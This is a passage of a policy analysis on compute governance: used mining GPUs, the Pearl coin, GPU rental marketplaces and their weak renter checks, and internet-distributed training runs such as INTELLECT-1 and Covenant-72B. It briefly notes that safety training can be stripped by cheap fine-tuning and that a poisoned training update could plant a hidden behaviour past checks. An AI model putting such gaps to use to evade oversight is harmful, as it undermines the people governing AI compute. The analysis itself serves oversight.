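*Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021), a study of the network's energy use updated after the Merge, gives a better estimate. From hundreds of benchmarks, McDonald estimated that mining hardware averaged 0.48 MH/s per watt by the end of Ethereum mining, give or take 0.08, and that the median card drew 109 watts. Multiplying the two gives 52 MH/s per card, which implies about 17 million cards, with a range of 14 to 20 million. Tom's Hardware guessed "closer to 20 million". The true number could be higher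 still, because people tend to benchmark newer, more efficient cards. Statistics from HiveOS, a program for managing mining machines, implied only 0.34 MH/s per watt in late 2021, which would mean 24 million cards.

The H100-equivalents are calculated from each card's TPP. For example, Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30 Series Ampere Graphics Cards Deep Dive* lists 285 trillion AI operations per second for the RTX 3090. That 16-bit figure assumes sparsity, so halving it gives a TPP of 142.5 × 16 = 2,280, or 0.14 H100-equivalents. The three RTX 30 cards in the table give nearly the same total because their hash rates rise roughly in step with their AI speed. Older cards and AMD's gaming cards lack the special circuits that make RTX cards fast at AI, and HiveOS reported that 45% of its cards were AMD's. If cards like the RX 580 supplied that share of the hash rate, the total would drop to about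 0.8 million H100-equivalents.

Even 0.8 million H100-equivalents is ten times the computing capacity of the largest data centre in August 2024. This figure is an upper bound on useful capacity, because H100-equivalents don't measure memory or interconnect, which mining cards lacked most.

### What a mining rig lacks

Each guess in mining is independent of the others. The card loads the large file once and then needs only a short message whenever a new block starts, so miners spent as little as possible on everything except the cards. McDonald found that a purpose-built machine, or rig, could run all its parts other than the cards on 20 watts. Most of the network's hash rate came from rigs with around six cards.

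Six cards don't fit side by side on an ordinary motherboard, so miners connected them through riser cables. These cables usually carry one data lane, while a full slot has sixteen. A lane of the older standard moves about 1 GB per second in each direction, compared with about 32 GB for an RTX 30 card in a full modern slot.

Suppose six RTX 3070s train the 561-million-parameter nanochat model together, each processing different text and averaging its gradients with the others' after every step. At 16 bits per number the gradients take 1.1 GB, and the usual averaging method makes each card send about 1.9 GB, which takes 1.9 seconds over a riser. If each card handles 8,192 tokens per step at 46% of peak speed, the calculation takes 0.7 seconds, so the cards spend over 70% of their time waiting for gradients to transfer.

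Fine-tuning with adapters largely avoids this problem. Adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model contain about 16 million numbers, so each card sends only about 50 MB per step, which takes a twentieth of a second. The compressed model needs about 5.8 GB, which leaves a tight 2 GB or so of an 8 GB card for everything else. The six cards could in principle process the 10 million tokens of the earlier fine-tuning example in 36 minutes to 3 hours.

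Memory is a harder limit. Six RTX 3070s have 48 GB between them, but a model too large for one card's 8 GB has to be split across several, which then wait for each other. A typical rig also has a cheap processor, 4 to 8 GB of main memory and a small drive, so it struggles to load a 16 GB model or prepare a large body of text. Its network connection only had to carry short messages for mining. Even gigabit Ethernet, at 0.125 GB per second for all six cards, is about 1/7,000th as fast as the NVLink connection on a single H100.

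An owner who wants to train models seriously has to replace the motherboard, processor, main memory, drive and risers. Used server parts for this cost roughly $1,000 to $2,000. The conversion makes little sense for six RTX 3070s, because a single RTX 5090, which launched at $1,999, has 86% of their combined TPP and draws less than half the power. It is worthwhile for six RTX 3090s, which together have 144 GB of memory and 0.86 H100-equivalents, enough to fine-tune models far too large for any single gaming card.

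A mining rig needs little or no change to run jobs that fit on one card, such as generating images, rendering animation, answering requests with a small language model, or running six separate small fine-tuning experiments.

### Where the cards went

Kiffer and colleagues measured how much of Ethereum's mining moved to other coins. Because coins use different tests, they collected the speeds of twelve popular cards on each test and converted the other coins' hash rates to Ethereum's units, using the conversion that gave the lowest result. The move peaked on the day of the Merge, when at least 41% of Ethereum's hash rate had reappeared on other coins, mostly on Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot of the network. Five months later at least 12% remained, or about 2 million cards at McDonald's average hash rate per card.

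Industry forecasts had been a little higher. The mining pool f2pool predicted in its *PoW Round Up* (2022) that other coins could support 20% in the long term. Harper (2022), in *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?*, expected 16%. By February 2023, the remaining miners earned about an eighth as much per guess as Ethereum had paid. Kiffer and colleagues found forum posts from people who kept mining because they hoped the coins would rise in value, used the heat, or believed in the cause.

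The other 88% left mining, and there is little evidence of what happened next. Many cards went to gamers. PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022) reported that miners sold cards before the Merge and that many models had halved in price since January. Harper found that the average prices of the RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090 fell by about 60% in the year to August 2022. These drops are consistent with a wave of resale, but the end of the pandemic chip shortage also lowered prices, so they aren't a reliable measure of how many cards were resold.

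Ethan Vera, an executive at the mining firm Luxor, estimated in The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* that 20% to 30% of miners had shut down within a day or so of the Merge. Others put their cards on rental marketplaces, though Kiffer and colleagues give no number. Nobody seems to have measured how many cards were scrapped. Mining wears fans and power circuits, and a buyer of a used card can't easily tell how long it ran.

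Two listed mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, kept their graphics cards and offered them for AI and scientific computing. Both reported heavy losses after the Merge. According to McDonald, Hut 8 had bought cards with a combined hash rate of 1.6 TH/s. That was 0.2% of the network's final total, so conversions like this account for a very small share of the cards.

### CoreWeave's different route

CoreWeave is the best-known former Ethereum miner in AI. Three commodities traders founded it in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, and from 2019 it rented out GPUs for rendering and other work. It then bought large numbers of data-centre chips from Nvidia, and stopped mining at the Merge. By the end of 2024 it operated more than 250,000 Nvidia GPUs in 32 data centres and had annual revenue of about $1.9 billion.

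Experience of finding electricity, running GPUs around the clock and managing thousands of machines carried over from mining to AI, but the old mining cards contributed little, because customers who train large models want H100s with fast links. Someone with ten rigs in a garage could not raise money for H100s the way a large operator could, and could only sell the old cards, rent them out or wait for another coin to mine.

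### Pearl and the mining rush of 2026

Another coin arrived in 2026 with Pearl, a blockchain whose miners multiply matrices, the large tables of numbers that neural networks also use. The protocol's inventors, Komargodski and Weinstein (2026), argue in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* that AI companies could use the same multiplication both for their own work and to earn coins.

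*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026), a preprint that had not yet passed peer review, tested whether miners do this. Pearl's software checks that a miner multiplied the matrices correctly, but not where they came from. Basu wrote a mining program that used random matrices, and a mining pool accepted 44 of its results. Basu also searched the text inside alpha-miner, the most popular mining program, and found 4,803 strings related to mining and none related to common AI software. While running, alpha-miner used at most 3.7 GB of card memory, compared with the 16 to 40 GB Basu would expect if it were running a language model on matrices of Pearl's size. Basu concluded that a network equivalent to 320,000 RTX 3090s, drawing about 112 megawatts, produced no useful AI computation.

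The evidence about alpha-miner is good but not conclusive. Basu acknowledges that programmers can hide or remove such strings, and that a miner could run a small model in little memory. The claim about the whole network is weaker. Basu examined 8,012 machines in a pool with 21% of Pearl's hash rate, but the speeds those machines reported add up to only about 5% of the network's. The figure of 320,000 is also not a count. It comes from dividing Pearl's hash rate, 24 million TH/s, by 75 TH/s per RTX 3090. One user in Kryptex's *Overclocking Database* reports 90 TH/s for that card, or 111 after tuning, which would reduce the number to between 216,000 and 267,000.

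Pearl's defenders can point to Together AI, a cloud company that sells access to a language model at a discount funded by Pearl's coins. Basu replies that Together AI runs the model on its own GPUs, separately from the miners, and that running a model while mining would slow a miner by an estimated 10% to 30%. Pearl also plans contracts under which customers would supply the matrices. Hashrate Index (2026), which covers the mining industry, is more sympathetic and calls the Together AI service the first real-world validation of the idea, but it also says that most of Pearl's "useful work" is inference nobody bought. Basu and Hashrate Index disagree on whether miners run AI models at all, but by both accounts paying customers use very little of the output.

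The speed of the response is better documented. Alpha-miner was publicly released on 15 May 2026. Within days, renters had taken more than 95% of the RTX 3090s on the rental marketplace Vast.ai. Their median price rose from 14.5 to 27.6 cents an hour in two weeks, after six flat months. Prices for cheaper cards rose 38% on average. Prices for data-centre GPUs, which few people rented for Pearl, rose 15% over the same period, so Basu attributes the 23-point difference to mining. That assumes prices for both kinds of card would otherwise have risen equally, which is uncertain in a year of shortage.

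Vast.ai had only about 2,000 machines with budget cards, so most of Pearl's cards must have come from elsewhere. About 61% of the machines Basu examined had speeds in the range of the RTX 3060 to RTX 3090, the generation that was new in Ethereum's last years of mining. Some of these cards had probably mined Ethereum. Other Pearl cards came from AI work, and Basu cites a miner who moved five RTX 5090s from an AI rental service to Pearl.

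Pearl's network had the equivalent of roughly 31,000 to 46,000 H100s by the end of May, a figure converted from RTX 3090s. It reached that size in about five weeks if it launched on 27 April, as Hashrate Index reports, though Basu puts the launch in about March. Miners collected about $1.6 million of coins a day at June's price, or $1.50 to $2.20 per H100-equivalent per hour, close to the cost of a one-year H100 contract between October 2025 and March 2026. Paying miners brought in scattered cards quickly but didn't make them cheaper than data-centre chips.

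To join, an owner only had to download a program and supply an address for the coins. An AI developer who offered the same money could probably attract many of the same cards, but cards that train one model have to exchange updates, and these would have to do so over their owners' internet connections. Pearl avoids this problem because its miners never need each other's results.

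## Vast.ai and the rental of strangers' graphics cards

Vast.ai, which calls itself the world's largest GPU marketplace, lets developers rent graphics cards by the hour from the hosts who own them. It advertises more than 20,000 GPUs, from gaming cards in private homes to H100s in certified data centres. At mid-2026 prices, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a rented RTX 4090 costs less than the $5 that new customers must pay in advance. Hosts must verify their identity before they can list a machine, but the sign-up steps that Vast.ai advertises to renters include no such check.

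### From a listed machine to a running job

Jake Cannell, a programmer who had written essays predicting that AI would improve as models grew, founded Vast.ai in 2016. According to the company's *Press Kit*, its founding idea was that whoever controls compute controls AI, and that this power should stay distributed. Easy access to computing power is therefore part of the company's stated purpose as well as its business.

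*Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, Vast.ai's page for hosts, sorts them into people with one to four servers at home, "GPU farms" with five or more, and data centres. Some hosts used to mine cryptocurrency. A host opens an account, verifies their identity, accepts a hosting agreement, and installs Linux, Nvidia's driver and Vast.ai's own software. They then set a price per GPU, an end date and the smallest number of GPUs a renter can take. If the owner of eight RTX 3090s sets that number to two, renters can take two, four or eight, and several renters may share the machine.

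The hardware then goes through a self-test that simulates real jobs, which Vast.ai describes in *Minimal Requirements for Verification*. Machines that pass become eligible for "verified" status, which depends on their uptime, equipment, measured speed on AI tasks and how much renters want that kind of GPU. According to *How Verification Works*, Vast.ai typically favours uptime of 99.99% or more, which allows less than an hour offline in a year. Newer data-centre chips rank ahead of gaming cards, and eight RTX 5090s in one machine rank well ahead of one. The whole process is automatic and checks only the machine, not the character of its owner or who rents it.

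The renter buys credit, searches the listings by model, memory, price or location, and accepts an offer, which fixes the price and end date for both sides. The renter can keep an on-demand rental until the end date. Reserved rentals cost less but require payment in advance. Interruptible rentals are the cheapest. Renters bid for them, and a job pauses if someone else bids more.

Vast.ai charges by the second while a job runs, and for storage as long as the renter's files stay on the machine. Hosts receive their asking price, and the price renters see may also include a marketplace fee. If a renter's credit runs out, the platform schedules their jobs and data for deletion. This prevents large unpaid bills, so Vast.ai has little commercial reason to ask who its renters are.

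### Who can see the job

The renter's program normally runs in a container, which packages it with the software it needs and separates it from everything else on the machine. Two renters who share a server can't see each other's files, but the host can in principle inspect both containers because they run on a computer the host fully controls.

Vast.ai's terms require hosts to isolate and protect renters' data, and the company advises renters to encrypt anything sensitive. In *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, it argues that hosts have little incentive to pry, because a verified listing takes time to earn and finding a valuable dataset among strangers' files takes effort. This is a reasonable argument about theft, but the same reasons make hosts unlikely to notice that a renter is training something harmful. Hosts also have no established way to message renters, even to report that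 they have repaired a fault.

Vast.ai has the renter's account details, payment record, internet address, choice of GPUs and rental length. It also handles the launch settings, which name the software package and any startup commands. A renter who picks a standard package for AI programming reveals the type of work but not the model or the training text. Vast.ai's *Data Processing Agreement* makes the customer the "controller" of any personal data and the company only the "processor". In data-protection law, a controller decides what the data are for and a processor handles them on the controller's instructions.

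Renters learn little about hosts. Nanos, Nishball and Patel rented a machine in Czechia for *Vast.ai*, a review written for the ClusterMAX rating of GPU clouds. Vast.ai told them only the provider's country, and they had to guess from the machine's internet address which of two companies ran it. They found the service's reliability unpredictable and judged that it was mainly for individual developers and hobbyists.

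### How much computing power is on offer

In November 2026, Vast.ai claimed on its home page, *Agent-Ready AI Infrastructure*, to have more than 20,000 GPUs of over 68 types, 40 data centres and 700,000 transactions a month. It had 17,000 GPUs in June, according to Vast.ai figures cited by the file-storage company Fast.io in *Vast.ai Review 2026* (2026).

The number of hosts is less certain. Fast.io gives 1,400, while an April version of Vast.ai's press material gives "350+". The two figures may count different things, such as registered and active owners. With 20,000 GPUs, the average is 14 or 57 per host, so although Vast.ai welcomes people with a single gaming PC, most of its GPUs must belong to people or companies that own many.

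Vast.ai doesn't publish how many of its GPUs are gaming cards, so its total computing power can only be given as a range. Its 20,000 GPUs would equal about 2,900 H100s if all were RTX 3090s, a common card on the site (20,000 × 0.144), and 20,000 if all were H100s. Fast.io calls consumer GPUs the "bread and butter" of the marketplace, and *Hardware & Infrastructure*, an independent guide to a rival platform, guesses that Vast.ai has hundreds of H100 listings at any moment. Neither is strong evidence, but both suggest a total in the lower half of the range.

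| Yardstick | Vast.ai, low estimate | Vast.ai, high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's threshold for monitoring (16 H100-equivalents) | 180 times | 1,250 times |
| Trend figure for the largest data centre, June 2026 (700,000) | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| AI chips likely to be running at the end of 2026 (40 million) | 0.007% | 0.05% |
| Time to match DeepSeek-V3's training (3 × 10^24 FLOP) | 27 days | 4 days |
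| Time to match Grok 4's training (5 × 10^26 FLOP) | 12 years | 1.7 years |

The training times assume that all the GPUs work together at 46% of their peak speed, as H100s in a single server can. GPUs in hundreds of separate places would reach a much smaller share of their peak, and no customer could rent them all at once. Even on these generous assumptions, the whole marketplace could not train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in a useful time. But it has plenty of capacity for fine-tuning, which needs only one machine at a time.

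### What an hour costs

Fast.io collected these prices in mid-2026 for a review that also promotes the storage it sells to the same customers, but they are specific enough to use as a rough guide. The last column divides Vast.ai's price by the chip's share of an H100's peak performance.

| GPU | Vast.ai, per hour | RunPod, per hour | Vast.ai, per H100-equivalent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | $0.34–0.50 | $0.34 | $1.02–1.50 |
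| A100, 80 GB | $0.50–0.80 | $1.19 | $1.59–2.54 |
| H100 | $0.90–1.87 | $1.99–2.79 | $0.90–1.87 |

A buyer gets about 6.5 times as much theoretical performance per dollar from an RTX 4090 as from an H100, but a renter gets no clear advantage. This may be because rents follow usable performance, and the H100's memory and links make more of its speed usable. Gaming cards suit hosts better because they earn back their price sooner. An RTX 4090 rented continuously at $0.34 an hour earns back its launch price in 196 days, while an H100 that cost $31,000 takes almost two years even at $1.87 an hour. The owner also pays for electricity, which Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* estimates at $40 to $50 a month for an RTX 4090 running around the clock, about a fifth of what the card would earn at $0.34 an hour.

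Conventional clouds charge more than Vast.ai. According to Fast.io, an H100 costs $2.99 an hour from Lambda, which runs its own data centres, and up to $12.29 from Amazon. However, Vast.ai's listed prices leave out some costs. Fast.io advises renters to budget 30% to 50% above the lowest GPU price for storage and data transfer. Interruptions on unverified machines add another 20% to 40%, so a 14-hour run listed at $1.00 an hour could cost about $1.29 an hour.

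The price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 providers and customers each month and reports the middle half of the prices they give. At March's price of $2.35 an hour, a year's rental costs about $20,600, slightly more than Compute Exchange's estimate for a used H100 card, though the rental also includes the server, power and cooling. The market was so tight that half of the providers SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left, and some customers paid Amazon $14 an hour per GPU for spare B200 capacity.

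Vast.ai's mid-2026 prices for an H100 were below the March contract price despite the shortage. Contract customers pay for many GPUs with fast links and guaranteed service, while a low marketplace price may apply to only a few machines. SemiAnalysis notes that conventional providers leave their hourly price unchanged for long periods and sell out. On a marketplace, each host can change the price of the next rental at any time, which is why Pearl miners could nearly double the rent of an RTX 3090 on Vast.ai within two weeks in May.

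### The price of a fine-tuning job

Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on one RTX 4090, as in the earlier example, costs between 30 cents and $2.15 on Vast.ai, a few times more than the electricity would cost at home. At one such job a week, it would take more than 14 years for the rental fees to reach the price of a new RTX 4090. Buyers always have a card available and can keep private data at home, but renting is cheaper for occasional use.

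The table extends the calculation to larger jobs, pairing the fastest run with the lowest price and the slowest with the highest. The last three rows use H100s at 46% of peak speed.

| Job | GPU time | Cost on Vast.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model, 10 million tokens | 0.9–4.3 hours of an RTX 4090 | $0.30–2.15 |
| Full fine-tuning, 20 billion parameters, 100 million tokens | 3–15 hours of eight A100s | $12–96 |
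| 10^22 FLOP, the treaty's threshold for approving a training run | 6,100 hours of an H100 | $5,500–11,400 |
| 10^23 FLOP, the treaty's limit for changing an existing model | 61,000 hours of an H100 | $55,000–114,000 |
| Repeating the pretraining of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 | 440,000 hours of an H100 | $400,000–820,000 |

Renting the eight A100s costs as much as a restaurant meal, while the chips alone would cost $56,000 or more used. The jobs in the lower rows are harder to carry out than a reader might expect from the prices, because they need many H100s in one place. Vast.ai offers clusters of linked servers only on request, and Nanos and colleagues had not been able to try one.

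### Salad, RunPod and Akash

Salad, a company in Utah, has a larger network of gaming cards than Vast.ai. Tom's Hardware reports that Salad lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day and charges from $0.02 an hour. Their combined peak performance would equal that of about 5,000 H100s if they were all RTX 3070s, or about 20,000 if they were all RTX 4090s. Salad mostly runs trained models, and its network suits that better than training because separate cards can handle requests to a small model without exchanging data.

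The owners of the cards earn little. When Tom's Hardware examined Salad in 2021, the network was mining Ethereum, and owners had received an estimated $500,000, or 14%, of the $3.6 million their PCs had generated. There is no comparable figure for Salad's AI work. Two newer companies, Far Labs in Abu Dhabi and Evolving Edge in Texas, are building similar networks, where customers send requests and get answers but have no direct access to the hosts' machines. Because the platform decides which programs run, customers can't fine-tune a model unless the platform offers that service. The platform could also check requests in a way that Vast.ai cannot, because Vast.ai rents out the machine itself.

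RunPod's Secure Cloud runs in data centres, with about 99.5% uptime according to Fast.io. Its Community Cloud works more like Vast.ai, with GPUs that belong to independent owners. Both offer gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 alongside A100s and H100s.

In March 2025 RunPod added Instant Clusters, which link 16 to 64 H100s across several servers within minutes. The investment research firm Sacra says that they serve customers who train models of 400 billion parameters. They are probably the most important product for policy on any of these platforms, because renters can get linked H100s without negotiating a contract. Sixty-four H100s are four times the draft treaty's limit. At 46% of peak performance, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in four days and cost $12,000 to $17,000 at RunPod's ordinary H100 prices. Repeating the small Llama model's pretraining on them would still take over nine months.

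Akash uses a blockchain, a shared record that no single company keeps, to match customers with hardware owners and settle payments. In February 2026, it opened a test version of Homenode, which lets people rent out a home computer with an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 (Akash, 2026). The owner uses a USB stick to install a dedicated operating system that keeps rented jobs separate from personal files. Akash also invited small operators and owners of former mining hardware. Owners of other graphics cards can join a waiting list. Akash mentions no customer checks in its announcement, and the network is meant to work without a company in the middle.

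### Whom the platforms check

Vast.ai checks data-centre hosts most thoroughly. It collects documents on their ownership, identity and source of funds, and they must meet ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. Other hosts must verify their identity and sign an agreement. Renters can limit their search to the certified data centres, which cost more.

Under Vast.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company may collect a renter's name, address, email address, telephone number and payment details when they register and pay. It may check these details for signs of fraud and compare accounts to find people using several identities. It can also give information to the police or other government agencies, sometimes in response to a request without a court order. Vast.ai can therefore help investigate misuse after it happens, as long as the renter's details are genuine.

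Sanctions law also applies to renters. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service, RunPod requires users to declare that they are not in an embargoed country, acting for anyone who is, or on the US government's lists of prohibited parties. It can immediately suspend users who declare falsely. The rule does not cover what customers train, and it relies on their honesty, like the forms in the alleged ALX scheme.

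Money explains most of the difference in how Vast.ai checks hosts and renters. A dishonest host can steal data or take payment for a machine that doesn't work, and the platform would have to deal with the complaints. A dishonest renter who has paid in advance mostly threatens people outside the marketplace. The platform also pays hosts, so it needs to know where the money is going. There are also fewer hosts to check. Vast.ai claims over 120,000 customers, or between 86 and 340 per host, depending on which count of hosts is right.

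Platforms tighten their checks on renters when abuse costs them money. Vast.ai once gave new users $20 of free credit, and some of them used it to mine cryptocurrency. In an early thread titled *Vast.ai* on the forum of the AI course fast.ai, the company said it had cut the credit to $2 and would give it only after users verified their email address and set up billing. It said it might raise the amount again, depending on the balance between genuine users and miners.

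Vast.ai also claims six years without a major incident, and Fast.io found no public report of a serious security breach. Those claims are about the safety of customers' data. They can't show whether anyone has used rented cards to train a harmful model, because neither the company nor its hosts routinely look at what renters train.

### Who could check renters

Vast.ai is in the best position to check renters. It already verifies hosts and could apply the same process to renters. If a check took ten minutes of staff time, checking all 120,000 customers once would take 20,000 hours, or about ten people working for a year. Checking all 700,000 transactions each month would take more than 700 full-time staff. Any workable system would therefore check customers at sign-up, or when their spending passed some limit, and let most rentals go ahead automatically. This would also suit the AI agents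 to which Vast.ai now markets its service. These programs rent GPUs on their owner's behalf, and only the owner can be checked.

A spending limit would spare hobbyists. Someone who fine-tunes small models could work for years without spending $5,000, while a run that reaches the draft treaty's limit for changing existing models costs at least ten times that. But some dangerous work, such as removing the safety training from a downloaded model, can cost as little as any other small fine-tuning job, so a limit low enough to catch it would catch almost everyone. Spending limits make more sense for finding people who train large models, and the platform would need to link rentals over time because one large job can look like many small ones.

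Hosts are badly placed to watch for misuse. Each sees only their own machines and has agreed to protect the renter's data. A host who inspected jobs would also drive away the many customers with legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as hospitals and small companies. Hosts could reasonably report an obvious crime, but regular monitoring by hundreds of strangers would create a new privacy problem.

Payment companies know more about renters than hosts do, and a bank has usually verified the holder of a credit card. Payment companies can also see payments to several rental platforms, which no single platform can. But a credit card company sees only that someone bought credit, so it can't tell whether $5,000 paid for about a week on 64 gaming cards or for more than a year of image generation on one. Vast.ai's *Billing* page also lists several outside companies for card and cryptocurrency payments,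 so none of them sees all of its customers.

The account holder may not be the person who uses the chips. SemiAnalysis reports that some renters sublet parts of their clusters during the shortage. A platform could require large renters to name their own customers, much as exporters have to ask where chips are going. That requirement would be easier to enforce on a company with a contract and a fixed cluster than on a renter who pays $5 and leaves the same afternoon.

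Competition makes it unlikely that one platform would require identity documents on its own. A renter who doesn't want to send one can open an account elsewhere within minutes, so the platform can lose harmless customers as well as dangerous ones. A legal duty to ask would remove that disadvantage among companies under the same law. But the US rule on rentals that BIS posted in November 2026 starts at the equivalent of 758 H100s, almost twelve times the size of RunPod's largest Instant Cluster.

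## Training one model on machines scattered across the internet

Gamers, former miners and Vast.ai's hosts own many graphics cards, but pretraining a large model requires many chips to work on the same model at once. Since 2024 several groups have done this with chips in different countries, connected over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues describe the largest public run in *Covenant-72B* (2026). It produced a model with 72 billion parameters, using about a thousandth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. It ran on servers full of data-centre chips, while home gaming cards have so far contributed only to much smaller runs.

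### Why ordinary connections are too slow

The usual way to train one model on many machines is to give each machine a full copy of the model and its own share of the text. After every step the machines average their gradients, so that all the copies change in the same way. A model with 72 billion parameters has 72 billion gradients, which take up 144 GB at 2 bytes each. A 100-megabit internet line carries 12.5 MB per second, so sending them once takes:

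144,000 MB ÷ 12.5 MB per second = 11,520 seconds, or 3.2 hours

Judging by its batch size, Covenant-72B needed about 165,000 steps, so uploading the gradients over the internet after every step would have taken 60 years. NVLink, which carries 450 GB per second in each direction, would send the gradients from one step out of an H100 in about 0.32 seconds. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would need 5,000 years at a typical household upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

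### Training alone and sharing a compressed update

The published solution is to communicate far less often. In 2023 Google researchers introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site starts from the same model and trains alone for a number of steps, H, on its own text. It then works out how far its copy has moved, and the sites average those movements:

movement = starting parameters − parameters after H steps

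new model = starting parameters − α × (average movement of all sites)

The factor α sets how far the shared model moves toward the average. If it is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' copies. Every site downloads the result and starts the next round. In the DiLoCo experiments, sites could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality.

Later methods also shrink what each site sends. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced SparseLoCo, which was used to train Covenant-72B. SparseLoCo divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each. Each number sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block. A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The site saves what it left out and adds it to the next update, so small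 but persistent changes are eventually sent.

To train Covenant-72B, each site uploaded an update of about 2 GB once every 30 steps. A 100-megabit line could upload that in under three minutes. This is about 2,200 times less data than sending 144 GB at every step.

Downloading takes longer, because every site needs the updates of all the others. With 20 sites, that is about 38 GB per round. Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds of communication per 20 minutes of training, on links limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At that speed, the downloads alone should take about ten minutes. The reported time may be shorter because the limits applied to each GPU instead of each server, or because some transfers overlapped with training. If the chips had waited ten minutes per round, they would have been idle for a third of the time, instead of the 5.5%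 that the paper reports.

A further refinement, Streaming DiLoCo, hides much of the waiting. It sends the model in pieces while the chips carry on training.

### What the shortcuts cost

When sites train separately, their models diverge, and the average of several good models is usually a little worse than one model trained on all the text. This quality gap grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reads the published experiments as showing that going from one site to eight hurts quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend, it estimates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one data centre to reach the same quality.

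In the runs that Rahman (2026) modelled in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, training copies separately between exchanges wasted 2% to 10% of the compute, compression wasted about 1%, and averaging many copies wasted 10% to 85%. Averaging wastes less compute with larger models because their copies stay more alike.

### Sites that fail or cheat

Machines on the internet drop out without warning. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the start-up Prime Intellect dealt with this in its first large run. Every server sent a signal every two seconds, and the software removed any server that had been silent for six seconds. The rest averaged their updates without it. A new server needed 30 to 60 minutes to download the current model, while the others paused. Losing one server did little harm, but when four of twelve disappeared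 together, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

Prime Intellect chose its contributors, but Covenant-72B let anyone with suitable hardware join and rewarded them through Bittensor, a blockchain on which people contribute computing power for AI work. Its organisers therefore had to assume that some participants would fake their results. A checking program measured how much a participant's update changed the model's error on small samples of the text assigned to that participant and of other text. Someone who had trained on the assigned text should have improved the model most on that text. An update that helped more on other text earned a negative score, since its sender had probably copied somebody else's work. The software also scaled each update to the typical size, so that nobody could dominate the model with one very large change.

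Testing whether an update reduces prediction error is a sensible defence against freeloaders but a weaker one against sabotage. An update can improve the model's predictions and still teach it a hidden behaviour, which the test might not catch.

### The public runs

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens in 42 days in October and November 2024, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Thirty companies and individuals contributed servers with eight H100s each, in up to eight data centres on three continents. The run started with four servers and peaked at 14, or 112 H100s. The sites exchanged updates every 100 steps, or about every 38 minutes. The chips reached 43% of their peak speed without any communication, 41% when all the servers were in the United States, and 36% when they were spread around the world.

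INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, trained on the same number of tokens in ordinary data centres, scored 35.1% and 46.9%. INTELLECT-1 was therefore about average for its size by the standards of early 2023. Epoch AI puts its general ability close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model trained with a similar amount of compute at about the same time.

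Prime Intellect trained its next model, *INTELLECT-2* (2025), with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Prime Intellect started from a finished open-weight model with 32 billion parameters and let anyone join. More than 800 machines took part, according to Epoch AI, and writing the answers took four times as much compute as training on them. At 16 bits per parameter the model fills 64 GB, so a contributor would have needed three RTX 4090s to hold one uncompressed copy. For INTELLECT-3, a larger run of the same kind, Prime Intellect used a single central cluster.

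In 2025, Nous Research trained Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters, on its Psyche network. The run accepted only approved participants. The model had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens when Lidin and colleagues tested it, which works out to about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the standard formula (6 × parameters × tokens). At 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone take up 80 GB, so a single gaming card couldn't have held a copy of the model.

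Covenant-72B followed, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, and up to 20 servers, or 160 chips (about 360 H100-equivalents), contributed to each round. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. Training was still under way in December 2025, and its rounds add up to at least 80 days.

Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on all three pretrained models and on three models trained in central data centres. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to a short description, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. The compute figures come from the standard formula.

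| Model | Trained over | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion parameters | internet | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% | 70.3% | 44.8% |
| Consilience, 40 billion | internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% | 63.7% | 31.1% |
| Covenant-72B | internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% | 80.6% | 56.8% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | data centre | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7% | 76.2% | 45.1% |
| LLM360 K2, 65 billion | data centre | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% | 82.9% | 53.8% |
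| LLaMA-2-70B | data centre | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% | 84.3% | 57.4% |

INTELLECT-1 scores lower on MMLU here than in its own report because this version of the test gives the model no worked examples. Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU and scored below the much smaller INTELLECT-1 on all three tests, so size and token count alone don't make a good model. Covenant-72B scored about as well as K2 and LLaMA-2-70B with less compute, which is the strongest evidence so far that the method works at this scale. But LLaMA-2-70B dates from July 2023, and Covenant-72B's developers trained on newer, better-filtered text. They say the comparison isn't fully controlled, so it can't show how much training over the internet reduced quality. After fine-tuning for conversation, Covenant-72B did better than K2 at following instructions (65% to 46%) and worse on school maths (64% to 79%).

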